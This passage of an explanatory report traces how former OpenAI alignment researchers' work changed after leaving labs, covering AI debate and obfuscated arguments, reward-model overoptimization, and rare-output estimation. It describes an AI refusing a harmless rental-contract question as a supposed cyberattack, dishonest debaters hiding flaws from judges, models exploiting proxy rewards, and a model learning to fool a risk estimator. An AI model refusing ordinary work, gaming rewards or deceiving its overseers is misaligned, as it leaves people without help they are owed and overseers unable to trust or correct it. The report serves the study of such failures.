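The researchers also tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls the idea the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as a method that scored 0.78 on the small models, so the researchers may never have tested the best method at full scale.

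Running all the agents cost about $18,000, which an outsider with a small grant could have paid. The study came partly out of Anthropic's Fellows programme, which uses open-weight models for all its projects. Only the trial on Claude Sonnet 4 required a lab. It was a small part of the work but an important one, because the researchers would not otherwise have known that the idea failed to carry over. Leike and Kirchner had access to far more compute than most outsiders, but they mostly didn't need it for this study.

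In an August 2026 follow-up, Anthropic had agents retrain models to reduce ten common failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. The follow-up cites Leike and Sutskever's plan, which OpenAI announced in 2023, as a source for the idea of automating alignment research. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024, and by 2026 Anthropic was carrying out the plan.

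### Burns and Schulman

Collin Burns, first author of the weak-to-strong paper, took longer to move to Anthropic. He had left OpenAI by August 2024, and his LinkedIn profile lists December as the start of his job at Anthropic, according to MeriTalk.

Researchers there were working on his old question. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) extends work from 2022 in which Burns and others tested, in simple settings, whether they could bring out what a model already knows without giving it any correct answers. Without even a weak supervisor, the newer method searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another, then trains the model on them. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained this way performed about as well as one trained with human supervision. An outsider could have developed the method on an open-weight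 model but could not have tested it on Claude.

In April 2026 Burns chose to give up lab resources for a post at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models for the US government. He had plenty of compute at the time, so a shortage can't explain the move. He lasted four days, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*, and the Washington Post reported that the White House had him removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. If he had stayed, his audience would have become the government and his work would have shifted from training methods to testing.

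John Schulman followed Leike to Anthropic to concentrate on alignment, so he seems to have chosen the lab for work he already had in mind. In February 2025 he left Anthropic for Thinking Machines, the company behind Tinker.

### The researchers who left lab research

Leopold Aschenbrenner's work changed more than that of anyone else from the team. He had contributed to the Superalignment plan's announcement and co-written the weak-to-strong paper. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024 over an alleged leak.

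That June Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay arguing that artificial general intelligence could arrive within years and change the economy and the balance of power between countries. *Situational Awareness, the hedge fund making headlines, explained* (Buchwald, 2026) describes the essay as the rationale for the investment fund of the same name, which Aschenbrenner founded later that year. The founders of the payments company Stripe were among his first backers. He had no professional investing experience, according to The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?*, but the fund did extremely well for two years by buying shares in companies that supply AI developers with chips, data centres and power. It also bought a stake in Anthropic, where several of his former colleagues worked.

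The fund had borrowed heavily, and when AI shares fell in July 2026 it had to sell most of its public holdings to Citadel, a larger rival, at a discount. Its assets fell from about $30 billion to about $8 billion within the month, according to Entrepreneur's *This 24-Year-Old Hedge Fund Prodigy Was Called the ‘Nostradamus of AI’*. Aschenbrenner has not gone back to research since. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reported that in November he was exploring plans to rebuild the fund and trade with borrowed money again.

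A lack of compute is unlikely to explain this change. By 2025 Aschenbrenner ran a business worth billions of dollars. Most of that money belonged to his investors, but a weak-to-strong study on small models costs a few thousand dollars and OpenAI's code for it was public, so he could easily have resumed the work.

The selection explanation fits his case better. Before he joined OpenAI, he had worked at the philanthropic FTX Future Fund and written for a general audience about how few people were working on alignment. Machine learning experiments were the exception in his career. He also published the essay only about two months after his dismissal, so he had probably formed many of its ideas while still at the lab.

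William Saunders resigned in February 2024, before the team dissolved. His earlier research at OpenAI was experimental and included training models to write critiques that help people find flaws in other models' answers. After leaving, he turned to public policy. In August 2024 he and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote to Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful models. They said OpenAI's complaints about the bill "do not seem in good faith", as Goldman reported. Saunders testified to a US Senate subcommittee the following month.

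He was now asking how governments should deal with AI companies, and he was addressing lawmakers. He could hardly have done this as an OpenAI employee, so OpenAI had probably been holding him back. But a letter and a hearing take little time, so they are weak evidence of a lasting change in his research.

### Who chose which destination

| Researcher | Destination | Question | Method | Audience |
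|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | Anthropic | Same, with more on the behaviour of current products | Experiments, many of them now run by AI agents | Alignment researchers and Anthropic |
| Kirchner | Anthropic | Same | Experiments, many of them now run by AI agents | Same |
| Burns | Anthropic, then four days in government | Probably the same until 2026 | Probably the same until 2026 | Same until 2026 |
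| Aschenbrenner | His own investment fund | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Saunders | Public advocacy | Changed, at least for a time | Changed, at least for a time | Changed |

The people who kept a lab's compute also kept their agenda, as both the resource explanation and the selection explanation predict.

The kind of change in their work is more informative than the amount, because losing access to compute doesn't require leaving technical research. A researcher without a cluster who still cared about weak-to-strong generalization could study it on small models or try to prove something about it. As far as their public work shows, Aschenbrenner and Saunders did neither and left technical research altogether.

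Aschenbrenner expected artificial general intelligence within years, and Leike had put his name to a plan that said superintelligence could arrive this decade, so beliefs about timing alone don't explain why they took different paths. They probably disagreed more about what a person should do in response.

Aschenbrenner's dismissal seems the closest case here to a chance departure, since he had to leave whether or not he wanted to. The comparison still isn't random, because OpenAI chose whom to dismiss and another lab might have hesitated to hire someone accused of leaking. If so, the dismissal cut him off from lab research in a way that Leike's resignation did not, and the cause would be his reputation with employers rather than the price of chips.

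The group also has no known member who wanted to continue the experiments, could not get a job at another lab and had to find something else to do. Such a case would be the best test of the resource explanation. One of the 25 or so people OpenAI reassigned may have been in this position, but the best-known members all had other options.

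## Geoffrey Irving: from DeepMind to government and a theory-led nonprofit

Unlike Aschenbrenner and Saunders, Geoffrey Irving kept working on the same technical question after he gave up access to a lab's compute. The question is how people can supervise AI that is stronger than they are, and he has worked on it at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the British government's AISI and Resolution, a nonprofit he co-founded in June 2026. He both trained large models and proved theorems at the labs, so his case can show which of the two he dropped when he left, and why.

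### Debate

Irving joined OpenAI in 2017. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

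One of their examples is counting prime numbers. In a small version of the game, a debater called Alice says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The judge can test one number but has no time to count them all.

1. Alice has to say how many primes are in each half. She says 15 up to 50, which is right, and 11 from 51 to 100, where there are really 10.
2. Her opponent, Bob, has also counted, and he points to the second half.
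3. Alice splits that half in two, and Bob again points to the part where she is lying.
4. After about seven splits only one number is left. Alice is now claiming that 91 is prime, say, and the judge can check that it is 7 × 13.

A debate about the primes up to a trillion would take only about 40 splits. The judge's work hardly grows as the range gets larger, because the debaters do all the searching.

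Irving and colleagues also stated this as a theorem in complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. A judge with limited time can settle problems in the class NP by checking one proposed answer. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

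The theorem does not show that real people can judge real debates, and Irving and colleagues said only experiments could settle this. In their own tiny experiment, the judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time without a debate and 88.9 percent when two AI agents competed to convince it by revealing pixels.

### The obfuscated-arguments problem

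In a 2026 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Irving said he then hired Beth Barnes at OpenAI to test debate with human debaters. The debaters argued about physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. Saunders, who later joined the Superalignment team, built the website they used.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), reported that dishonest debaters kept finding tricks. Some gave evasive answers, so the researchers made everyone state explicit claims. Others said something ambiguous and chose the convenient meaning later, so the researchers added cross-examination. Then the debaters found a trick that no rule change could stop. A liar could build a long argument containing a mistake without knowing where the mistake was. The honest debater could tell the conclusion was wrong but couldn't find the mistake either, so she had nothing to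 show the judge.

Prime numbers can illustrate this too. A computer can quickly tell that a huge number isn't prime, but finding its factors can be so hard that encryption relies on the difficulty. Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is actually the product of two enormous primes. Any number that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, so she divides the candidates into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor.

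Both debaters know that exactly one of Alice's ten statements is false, but neither knows which. If Bob picks a range at random, he has one chance in ten of being right, and then Alice divides that range into ten smaller ones. After six rounds, the chance that he has picked correctly every time is one in a million.

The judge can't reject every long argument in which nobody can find a mistake, because many such arguments are honest. A liar can claim that a correct proof has an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate is reliable only for arguments short enough to search for mistakes or robust enough to survive a few. They believed that many important decisions could not be justified by either kind of argument.

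These experiments needed people, physics questions and a website, but no large model. They took place at a frontier lab, although Irving could have run them almost anywhere.

### Large models and theory at DeepMind

Irving's work at DeepMind did depend on a lab. He led a safety team and also teams that built the company's first large language models. One project was Sparrow, a dialogue model that researchers trained to answer factual questions and avoid racist statements. Irving told 80,000 Hours that when they later trained it to write poetry, it still gave inoffensive factual answers but readily wrote horrible poems about racism.

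He gives this as one reason he doubts that good behaviour in training will carry over to new situations. He argued about it with Dario Amodei at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought that a model trained on enough good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew more capable. Irving expected a sudden shift somewhere above human ability, where nobody has any data. This doubt, which he held years before he left the labs, is now his main argument for theory.

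He was also still doing theory. The 2018 theorem assumed that the honest debater could do an exponential amount of computation, which soon becomes impossible as problems get larger. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents rules under which an honest debater needs only a manageable amount, even against a dishonest opponent who uses exponentially more. DeepMind published the work in November 2023, a month before Irving left.

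The drawback of the new rules was that debaters had to write out their whole argument in a form that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument can be far too long to write, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. The next step was finding rules that let debaters examine only a small part of the argument without making obfuscation possible again. Irving took that step after he left, with some of the same co-authors. His move therefore did not cause his turn to proofs, and the selection explanation fits this part of his work well.

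### "A bad take"

Irving started at AISI in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, he said at the time that safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI, and that too few technical people worked close to policy. He also felt uneasy working in a lab day to day, because safety research there can speed up AI development as well as make it safer.

Two years later, as he was about to leave the institute, he described the decision differently in *Reflections on AISI*. He wrote that he had thought of the move as setting technical safety research aside to advise on policy. He had believed that most of the research he wanted to do belonged in a lab, which had deeper access to frontier models and could work at larger scale. He now called this "a bad take".

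The two accounts are compatible, since one explains why he wanted to work on policy and the other why he expected to give up research to do it. If the later account is right, his decision was influenced by a belief that he would lose the resources to do useful technical work, which he later decided was wrong. He wrote the later account shortly before starting an independent research organisation, so he had a reason to stress how much outsiders can do. It is still more informative than most statements by people who have left labs, because he says both that access mattered to him and that he overrated it.

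Irving still thinks some research is easiest to do inside a lab, such as work that needs full-scale reinforcement learning or full access to the internals of the most capable models, the two deepest levels of access described earlier. But he complains that people in labs easily come to see this work as the important part of safety research because they are best placed to do it. Shared tastes and groupthink narrow their choices further. He also told 80,000 Hours that after decades of success with experiments, machine learning researchers expect experiments to keep working and so have little reason to try theory.

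Irving probably overstates a little when he says that labs do hardly any theory. He did some himself at DeepMind, and two of his co-authors there, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras, still do, though they are a few people in a very large company.

### Advice and alignment at the institute

At AISI, Irving began writing for officials as well as researchers. Soon after he arrived, officials asked him to check the technical details of the safety commitments for the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

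At first, Irving spent about 80 percent of his technical advising time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular AI system is safe enough to use. The other 20 percent covered everything from statistics to forecasts of AI progress. By the end, he spent 80 percent of this time advising most of the institute's research teams and 20 percent on one narrow topic, alignment. His change of employer could explain the broad advice, because a government needs someone who can answer all sorts of questions, but it does not explain why he used much of his remaining time to return to debate.

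In May 2025 UK AISI published an alignment agenda that combined the two interests. The alignment team would sketch a safety case for a proposed method, look for gaps in the argument, and pay specialists outside the field to fill them. Its first sketch was about using debate to train honest AI. The team wanted "asymptotic guarantees", proofs that a training method will produce the intended behaviour given enough data, training time and other resources.

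The agenda listed seven problems for experimenters and seven for theorists, and pointed to further theory problems from the Alignment Research Center. One experiment was to test whether obfuscated arguments come up when today's AI models debate. Many of the other experiments also needed only people or existing models, so AISI did not have to match a lab's compute.

The team ran the Alignment Project to pay the outside specialists, a fund that Resolution's launch post later put at £30 million. It was also open to experimenters. According to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, the fund supports ways to stop AI systems from doing harm even if they try, and ways to build systems that don't try to.

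### Prover-estimator debate

Irving's main research result from this period came out in June 2025. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that Bob, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument made by Alice, the prover, is to be true. He no longer has to find the mistake in it.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives his own probability for the answer.
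2. Alice breaks her argument into smaller claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each claim and says how the claims depend on one another.
4. Alice picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
5. They repeat this with the claim she picked, until it is simple enough for a human judge to check.

If we ignore a scaling factor that makes later rounds count for more, Alice's reward in each round is:

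reward = direction × (outcome − Bob's probability)

The direction is +1 if Alice says Bob's probability is too low, −1 if she says it is too high and 0 if she says it is about right. The outcome is 1 for true and 0 for false. The judge decides the outcome in the last round. In earlier rounds it comes from Bob's new probabilities, so Alice gains if they contradict what he said before. In every round, Bob loses the same amount that Alice gains.

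Now suppose Alice tries the trick with the ten ranges again. Bob says that exactly one of her ten statements is false and that each is 90 percent likely to be true. He doesn't need to know where the factor is. To keep the example short, assume the judge can check a whole range at once. Alice picks a range and says that 90 percent is too low. She gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time:

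0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

If she says that 90 percent is too high, she also earns zero on average, even though nobody has found the factor. Alice also gets a small starting reward when her answer matches Bob's first estimate. She gets this reward for an honest answer but not for this lie, so she does better by telling the truth.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that something similar holds for any dishonest strategy. Bob can always give probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, and he needs only moderately more computation than she does. However, their proof builds Bob by a procedure that uses the right answers at every step, so nobody could run it. It shows that a good Bob exists, but training would still have to find him. The bound on his computation also grows very fast with the number of claims in each round. With ten claims, one factor in the bound is about a billion.

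### When honest arguments lose

Bob's new power creates a problem for honest provers. If a correct proof has 100 steps, all of which have to be right, Bob can say that each step is 99 percent likely to be true and that exactly one is false. He has then denied a true conclusion while being off by only one percentage point on each step, so Alice gains very little by exposing him.

The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments. An argument is stable, with a constant called ρ (rho), if small doubts about its parts can cause only a limited doubt about its conclusion:

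chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

Here ε is the largest chance that any one part is wrong. For the 100-step proof, ρ is 100, so a 1 percent doubt about each step can overturn the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this kind of precise reasoning with a claim that most studies of a drug found that it works. If two-thirds of the studies found this, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority was lost, so ρ is 4. A 1 percent doubt about each study then causes at most a 4 percent doubt about the conclusion.

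In training, it takes roughly ρᵈ debates, where d is the number of rounds, before honesty is clearly a better strategy than lying. With three rounds, that is 64 debates if ρ is 4 and a million if ρ is 100. If Alice has only an unstable argument for a true answer, she can lose. A liar still gains nothing, so the protocol is safe in such cases, but it isn't useful.

The first version of the theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Three of the co-authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and corrected it, and the corrected paper is from July 2026. All three work at American universities, so this research does not depend on a lab for researchers either.

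Barnes, who had helped discover the original problem, doubted that the new protocol solved it. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary for other alignment researchers (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), she praised the mathematics but thought the protocol did not solve the examples in her original report. She said the hard part had always been telling complicated honest arguments from dishonest ones, since anyone can stay safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. Her objection is strong because when an argument is unstable, the protocol does reject the honest version along with the dishonest one. Irving agreed with her that the field needed better experiments, and he told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that there was still no good solution.

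The experiments so far are encouraging but limited. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sums up three studies with human and AI judges. The judges were more accurate when they watched a debate than when they questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Irving thinks that most experiments since Barnes's have been too small to detect obfuscated arguments, so they can't show that the problem is rare. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises a separate concern that even honest debaters might reveal information they should have kept private.

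| Open question about debate | How to answer it | Does it take a lab's compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Can an honest debater win without far more computation than a liar? | Proofs | No |
| Do the questions people care about have stable arguments? | Debates between people or existing models | No |
| Do people judge the final, simple claims correctly? | Experiments with people | No |
| Does training produce honest debaters? | Theory of how models learn, then training experiments | Not for small models, but probably for frontier models |

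Irving could therefore do much of his old research at AISI, but he could not train a frontier model by debate and see whether it became honest.

### Why Resolution chose theory

Irving left AISI in 2026 for family reasons. His partner was better off in the United States, and he considered London and the San Francisco Bay Area the two places where he could do his work. He founded Resolution, at first called Sequent, with colleagues from AISI's alignment team and researchers from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies alignment using singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its research areas include debate and other scalable oversight, learning theory, agent foundations and the "personas" that models take on, so his agenda is now wider than it was at DeepMind.

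His main argument for theory is that experiments on today's models may be a poor guide to superintelligence. He compares this to training a Go program against a weak player, where it learns tricks that beat that player but then loses badly to a strong one. Similarly, a model might learn to satisfy human supervisors while it is weaker than they are, then behave differently once they can no longer follow its work. Labs deal with this by experimenting on the most advanced models they have, but none of these is superintelligent yet. Researchers can at least describe that situation mathematically, even though nobody can test it.

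Irving's interviewer, Tom Reed, countered that more capable models may also be better at carrying good behaviour into new situations. Irving replied that Claude Fable had recently refused to answer a question about his rental contract because it took the question for a cyberattack. The anecdote shows that safety training still goes wrong, but refusing a harmless question is very different from the failure he fears. He accepts that the labs' experimental approach might be right, and wants people to try both approaches.

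Resolution is also betting that AI will speed up theory more than experiments. A computer can check a proof, so mathematics is a good task for AI to learn and to do without much supervision. In its launch post, Resolution cites AI's recent disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous geometry problem, as a sign that this is now possible. It expects people to keep doing much of the work of choosing good definitions, which is harder to automate. Resolution also admits in the post that no theory nonprofit has yet changed how labs train frontier models.

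Resolution's launch post gives two reasons for not doing this work inside a lab, though it acknowledges that joining one would have made it easier to get access to models and see how labs train them. The first is "We might need to yell", meaning that researchers who find only obstacles to alignment can warn people more loudly if they don't work for an AI company. The founders also feared that urgent work on current models would draw them away from other approaches, even if a lab had promised them freedom.

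### What the $160 million grant shows

Later in 2026, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. The guaranteed portion is $108 million, which includes a small budget for grants to others. The remaining $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute the organisation needs. The full amount would exceed the goal of $100 million to $150 million that Resolution gave in its launch post.

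This looks like a test of the resource explanation, since Irving could now buy a lot of compute. But he did not go back to training large models. Resolution plans to spend its compute money on AI systems that help with reasoning and on small and medium-sized experiments, with "no large training runs!"

But $160 million is small beside a lab's budget. On the rough estimate given earlier, training GPT-5 took about $92 million of compute. If Resolution had 60 staff who cost $500,000 each per year, they would cost $90 million over three years. That would leave $70 million of the full grant, which is not enough for one training run on the scale of GPT-5. Resolution also cannot buy the weights of a closed frontier model. It may have ruled out large training runs because it could not afford any from which the labs would learn something new. In that case a lack of compute still shapes its agenda,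 because an organisation with less compute than the labs can add the most by working on theory.

This reply doesn't explain everything. The same $70 million would pay for about seven reinforcement learning runs at GPT-5's estimated cost of $9 million each. Resolution could have made such experiments its main project, using a large open-weight model, but chose not to. Irving could also have regained a lab's resources by joining one. He was moving to the Bay Area, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, and with his record he could probably have found a job at either. His decision to found a nonprofit instead is stronger evidence against the resource explanation than how he plans to spend the grant.

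Irving's beliefs are the explanation that best fits this last move. He had long doubted that good behaviour would carry over to superintelligence, and at AISI he also came to think that outsiders could do important technical research. The wishes of the funder, Coefficient Giving, probably mattered less, because Resolution published its plan before announcing the grant, although Coefficient Giving might not have funded a different plan.

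A fairer test may come if Resolution's early projects succeed. It then hopes to raise at least ten times its original goal, or more than $1 billion. With that money, it could afford a training run on the scale of GPT-5 and would have to decide whether to do one.

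## Jacob Hilton: from reward-model experiments to theory

Jacob Hilton changed his method much more than Geoffrey Irving, who was already proving theorems at DeepMind and partly continued that work after leaving. Hilton trained language models and measured the results at OpenAI, but he has mostly done mathematics since moving to the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

Hilton moved from OpenAI to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2023, probably in the first half of the year. On 1 February he posted on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, about his OpenAI research on scaling laws. On 12 June he co-signed a job advertisement, *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, which names him as one of three permanent members of ARC's theory team.

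This was just before Llama 2 came out, so if losing compute pushed anyone into theory, Hilton is a likely candidate.

Hilton does not seem to have explained publicly why he left OpenAI, and he has not publicly blamed a lack of compute. His criticism of the company concerns how it is run. In April 2025 he and 11 other former employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and their brief accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots, as Goldman reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (2025). Since he was willing to say that in court, he could also have complained about compute, though confidentiality terms might have kept him from giving details.

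### Reward-model overoptimization

One of Hilton's last studies at OpenAI measured one way reinforcement learning from human feedback goes wrong. The company uses people's ratings to train a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then trains a chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. But the reward model only approximates what people want, so a chatbot trained hard enough against it will find answers that score well but people would dislike. Researchers call this overoptimization. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

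Measuring the effect with real people would take a huge number of ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore let a large reward model stand in for the people:

1. The "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, compared pairs of answers and labelled the better one in each pair.
2. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels.
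3. They optimized the answers of a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy. They did this either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which means generating n answers and keeping the one that the proxy scores highest.
4. They used the gold model to find out how good the resulting answers really were.

As the optimization went on, the gold score rose at first and then fell, although the proxy score was still going up.

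To describe the curve, they needed a measure of how far optimization had moved the language model from its starting point. They used the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the old and new versions give to the same answers, and took its square root, d. Two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

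In both formulas, α represents the early gains and β represents how strongly overoptimization reduces them. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the answer with the highest proxy score from about 1,400. Picking from 60,000 answers gives a higher proxy score but a gold score of only 1.16.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The constants also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the researchers could predict how high the gold score would get with a proxy of a given size. Penalising the language model for drifting from its starting point, a common precaution, worked no better than stopping the training early.

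The study also contained a little theory. If a proxy score were the true score plus independent random noise, optimization would partly select for noise. If the noise varied as much as the true score, the true score would keep rising, but only half as fast as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues proved a version of this. Since their gold score fell, this simple kind of noise could not be the whole problem.

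In 2022 these experiments depended on OpenAI, because the GPT-3 models and the gold reward model were closed. But the models are small by today's standards. Training the largest proxy once would take about an hour on an H100 chip and cost about $2, assuming 500-token answers and the rental price and efficiency given earlier. The whole study took many such runs and reinforcement learning, but an outsider with a small grant and open-weight models could now do something very similar.

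Others have continued this research. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a chatbot on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how the effect depends on the amount of preference data, and still aims to find accurate scaling laws. Hilton had an obvious and affordable follow-up to his own work, but he doesn't seem to have returned to it.

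### Heuristic explanations

At the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Hilton and his colleagues try to explain a neural network's behaviour from its weights. ARC has described this as an attempt to combine interpretability with formal verification, which proves that a system does what it should. A full proof about a large network would probably be far too long to find, so ARC looks for heuristic explanations, in which researchers may assume that two quantities are unrelated until someone finds a connection between them.

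In June 2024 Hilton proposed a method for judging such explanations, called surprise accounting. It measures, in bits, how surprising a result remains given the explanation, then adds the bits needed for the explanation itself. His example was a small logic circuit that outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. Treating each output as a coin toss gives 256 bits of surprise. An explanation based on the circuit's structure reduces the total to 23 bits.

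### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

A model can pass every test and still do something terrible in one of every ten million conversations. If it has a billion conversations daily, that would happen a hundred times a day.

The obvious way to estimate how often this happens is to run the model on many inputs and count. Suppose a tester can afford 65,536 runs and the behaviour has a probability of one in ten million:

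expected number of cases = 65,536 × 0.0000001 ≈ 0.0066

The tester has a 99.3 percent chance of seeing no misbehavior. In that case, she couldn't distinguish this model from one that misbehaves once in a billion runs, or never. If she sees one case, her estimate will be one in 65,536, about 150 times too high. To get within roughly 10 percent of the true rate, she needs about a hundred cases, which would take about a billion runs.

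Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for methods that do better with the same 65,536 runs. They used published language models, trained by other researchers, with one, two and four layers. The Qwen3 model in the emergent misalignment research described earlier has 94. The rare behaviour was a particular token being the model's top-ranked output, which had a probability between one in a hundred thousand and one in a billion. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each of eight kinds of random input. Because the models are so small, this would probably cost no more than a few hundred dollars today.

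One family of methods, importance sampling, looks for inputs that make the rare token likely, samples mostly from those, and then gives each of them less weight to correct for oversampling them.

Another method came more directly from ARC's theory. It runs the model on ordinary inputs and records the activations just before the output. It then splits each recording into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 recordings into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

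Suppose the model outputs the rare token only when both parts are unusually large, and each is that large once in 10,000 runs. Each part will be large in about six or seven of the real recordings, but they will almost certainly never both be large in the same one. Among the artificial recordings, about 43 will have both, which gives the correct probability, one in a hundred million. If the two parts are connected, the estimate will be wrong.

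Both approaches beat plain sampling, but importance sampling gave better estimates than ARC's own method. Wu and Hilton still wanted more methods like ARC's, because importance sampling works only if someone can find inputs that trigger the behaviour, and developers already search for those inputs and train against them. A model might also have a dangerous trigger that no search would find. Wu and Hilton compared this case to SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen SHA-256 output, but treating the function as random still gives an estimate of that output's probability.

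This is a good reason to continue, but the experiment was very different from the problem that concerned Wu and Hilton. The inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens and the behaviour was a single token, while they were mainly concerned with behaviour that unfolds over long outputs or many actions.

### ARC's move to simpler models

ARC moved to simpler networks instead of larger language models. According to the summary of Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*, the team turned to theoretical work on models such as multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. An MLP is one of the simplest kinds of neural network, and one with random weights has not learned anything yet.

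ARC's work on these networks is guided by a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. Roughly, anything you can estimate by running a network on random inputs, you should be able to estimate at least as well by analysing the network's structure, with the same amount of computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate how often all three hold together. Someone who knew the conditions were independent could estimate each probability with about three million runs and multiply the results.

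The same post describes 2025 as the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) fastest year of conceptual and theoretical progress since at least 2022. By 2026 ARC had methods that could compete with sampling on a class of problems about averages of random products. It also launched a public contest to improve on its algorithms for random MLPs.

| Period | Models | What the researchers wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
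| 2022, OpenAI | Language and reward models with up to 6 billion parameters | How far one can optimize against a reward model before the answers get worse |
| 2024, ARC | Language models with one to four layers | How likely a model is to output a particular rare token |
| 2025–2026, ARC | MLPs with random weights | Whether analysing a network can match running it many times |

ARC still wants to apply this work to frontier models eventually. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the plan is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The estimator would have to stay accurate during this training, since otherwise the model could learn to lower the estimate without lowering the actual risk, much as Hilton's language models learned to exploit a proxy reward.

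It is unclear whether results about random networks will ever get that far. *ARC's research agenda* (2026), by a mathematician moving into AI safety, finds the mathematics solid but its value for safety unclear. The mathematician discloses having applied unsuccessfully to work with ARC through a training programme.

### Paul Christiano's earlier move

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, had already made the same change. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation. While there, he led the research for *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*. He therefore helped develop the method whose failure Hilton later measured.

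He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). By early 2022, ARC had two researchers and described itself in *ARC is hiring!* as an organisation for theoretical research. It wanted strategies that would keep working however far developers scaled up machine learning. ARC says it is motivated by the belief that modern methods would lead to severe misalignment if scaled up far enough.

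Christiano then spent some time away from theory. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* records that he was head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute by 2024. He later became technical lead at its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. His government work included evaluating frontier models.

In 2026 Christiano returned to ARC as executive director, a title Hilton had held. Hilton stayed as vice president of research. Christiano also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee. He still advises the government centre, but he recuses himself there from all matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

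Christiano explains his choice in *Returning to ARC*. He estimates a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He argues that most current research is aimed at shaping how models generalise, stopping them from acting on bad intentions, or detecting misalignment. These approaches could all fail at about the same time, leaving people only months or years to find something new. He wants to do some of that thinking in advance.

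He also says ARC can succeed only if the behaviour of a neural network has an explanation, which he thinks very likely. Finding that explanation must also be not much harder than training the network was, and he gives this less than even odds. At present he can give GPT-5.6 simple mathematics problems and count how many it solves, but he can't predict its success rate by analysing the model.

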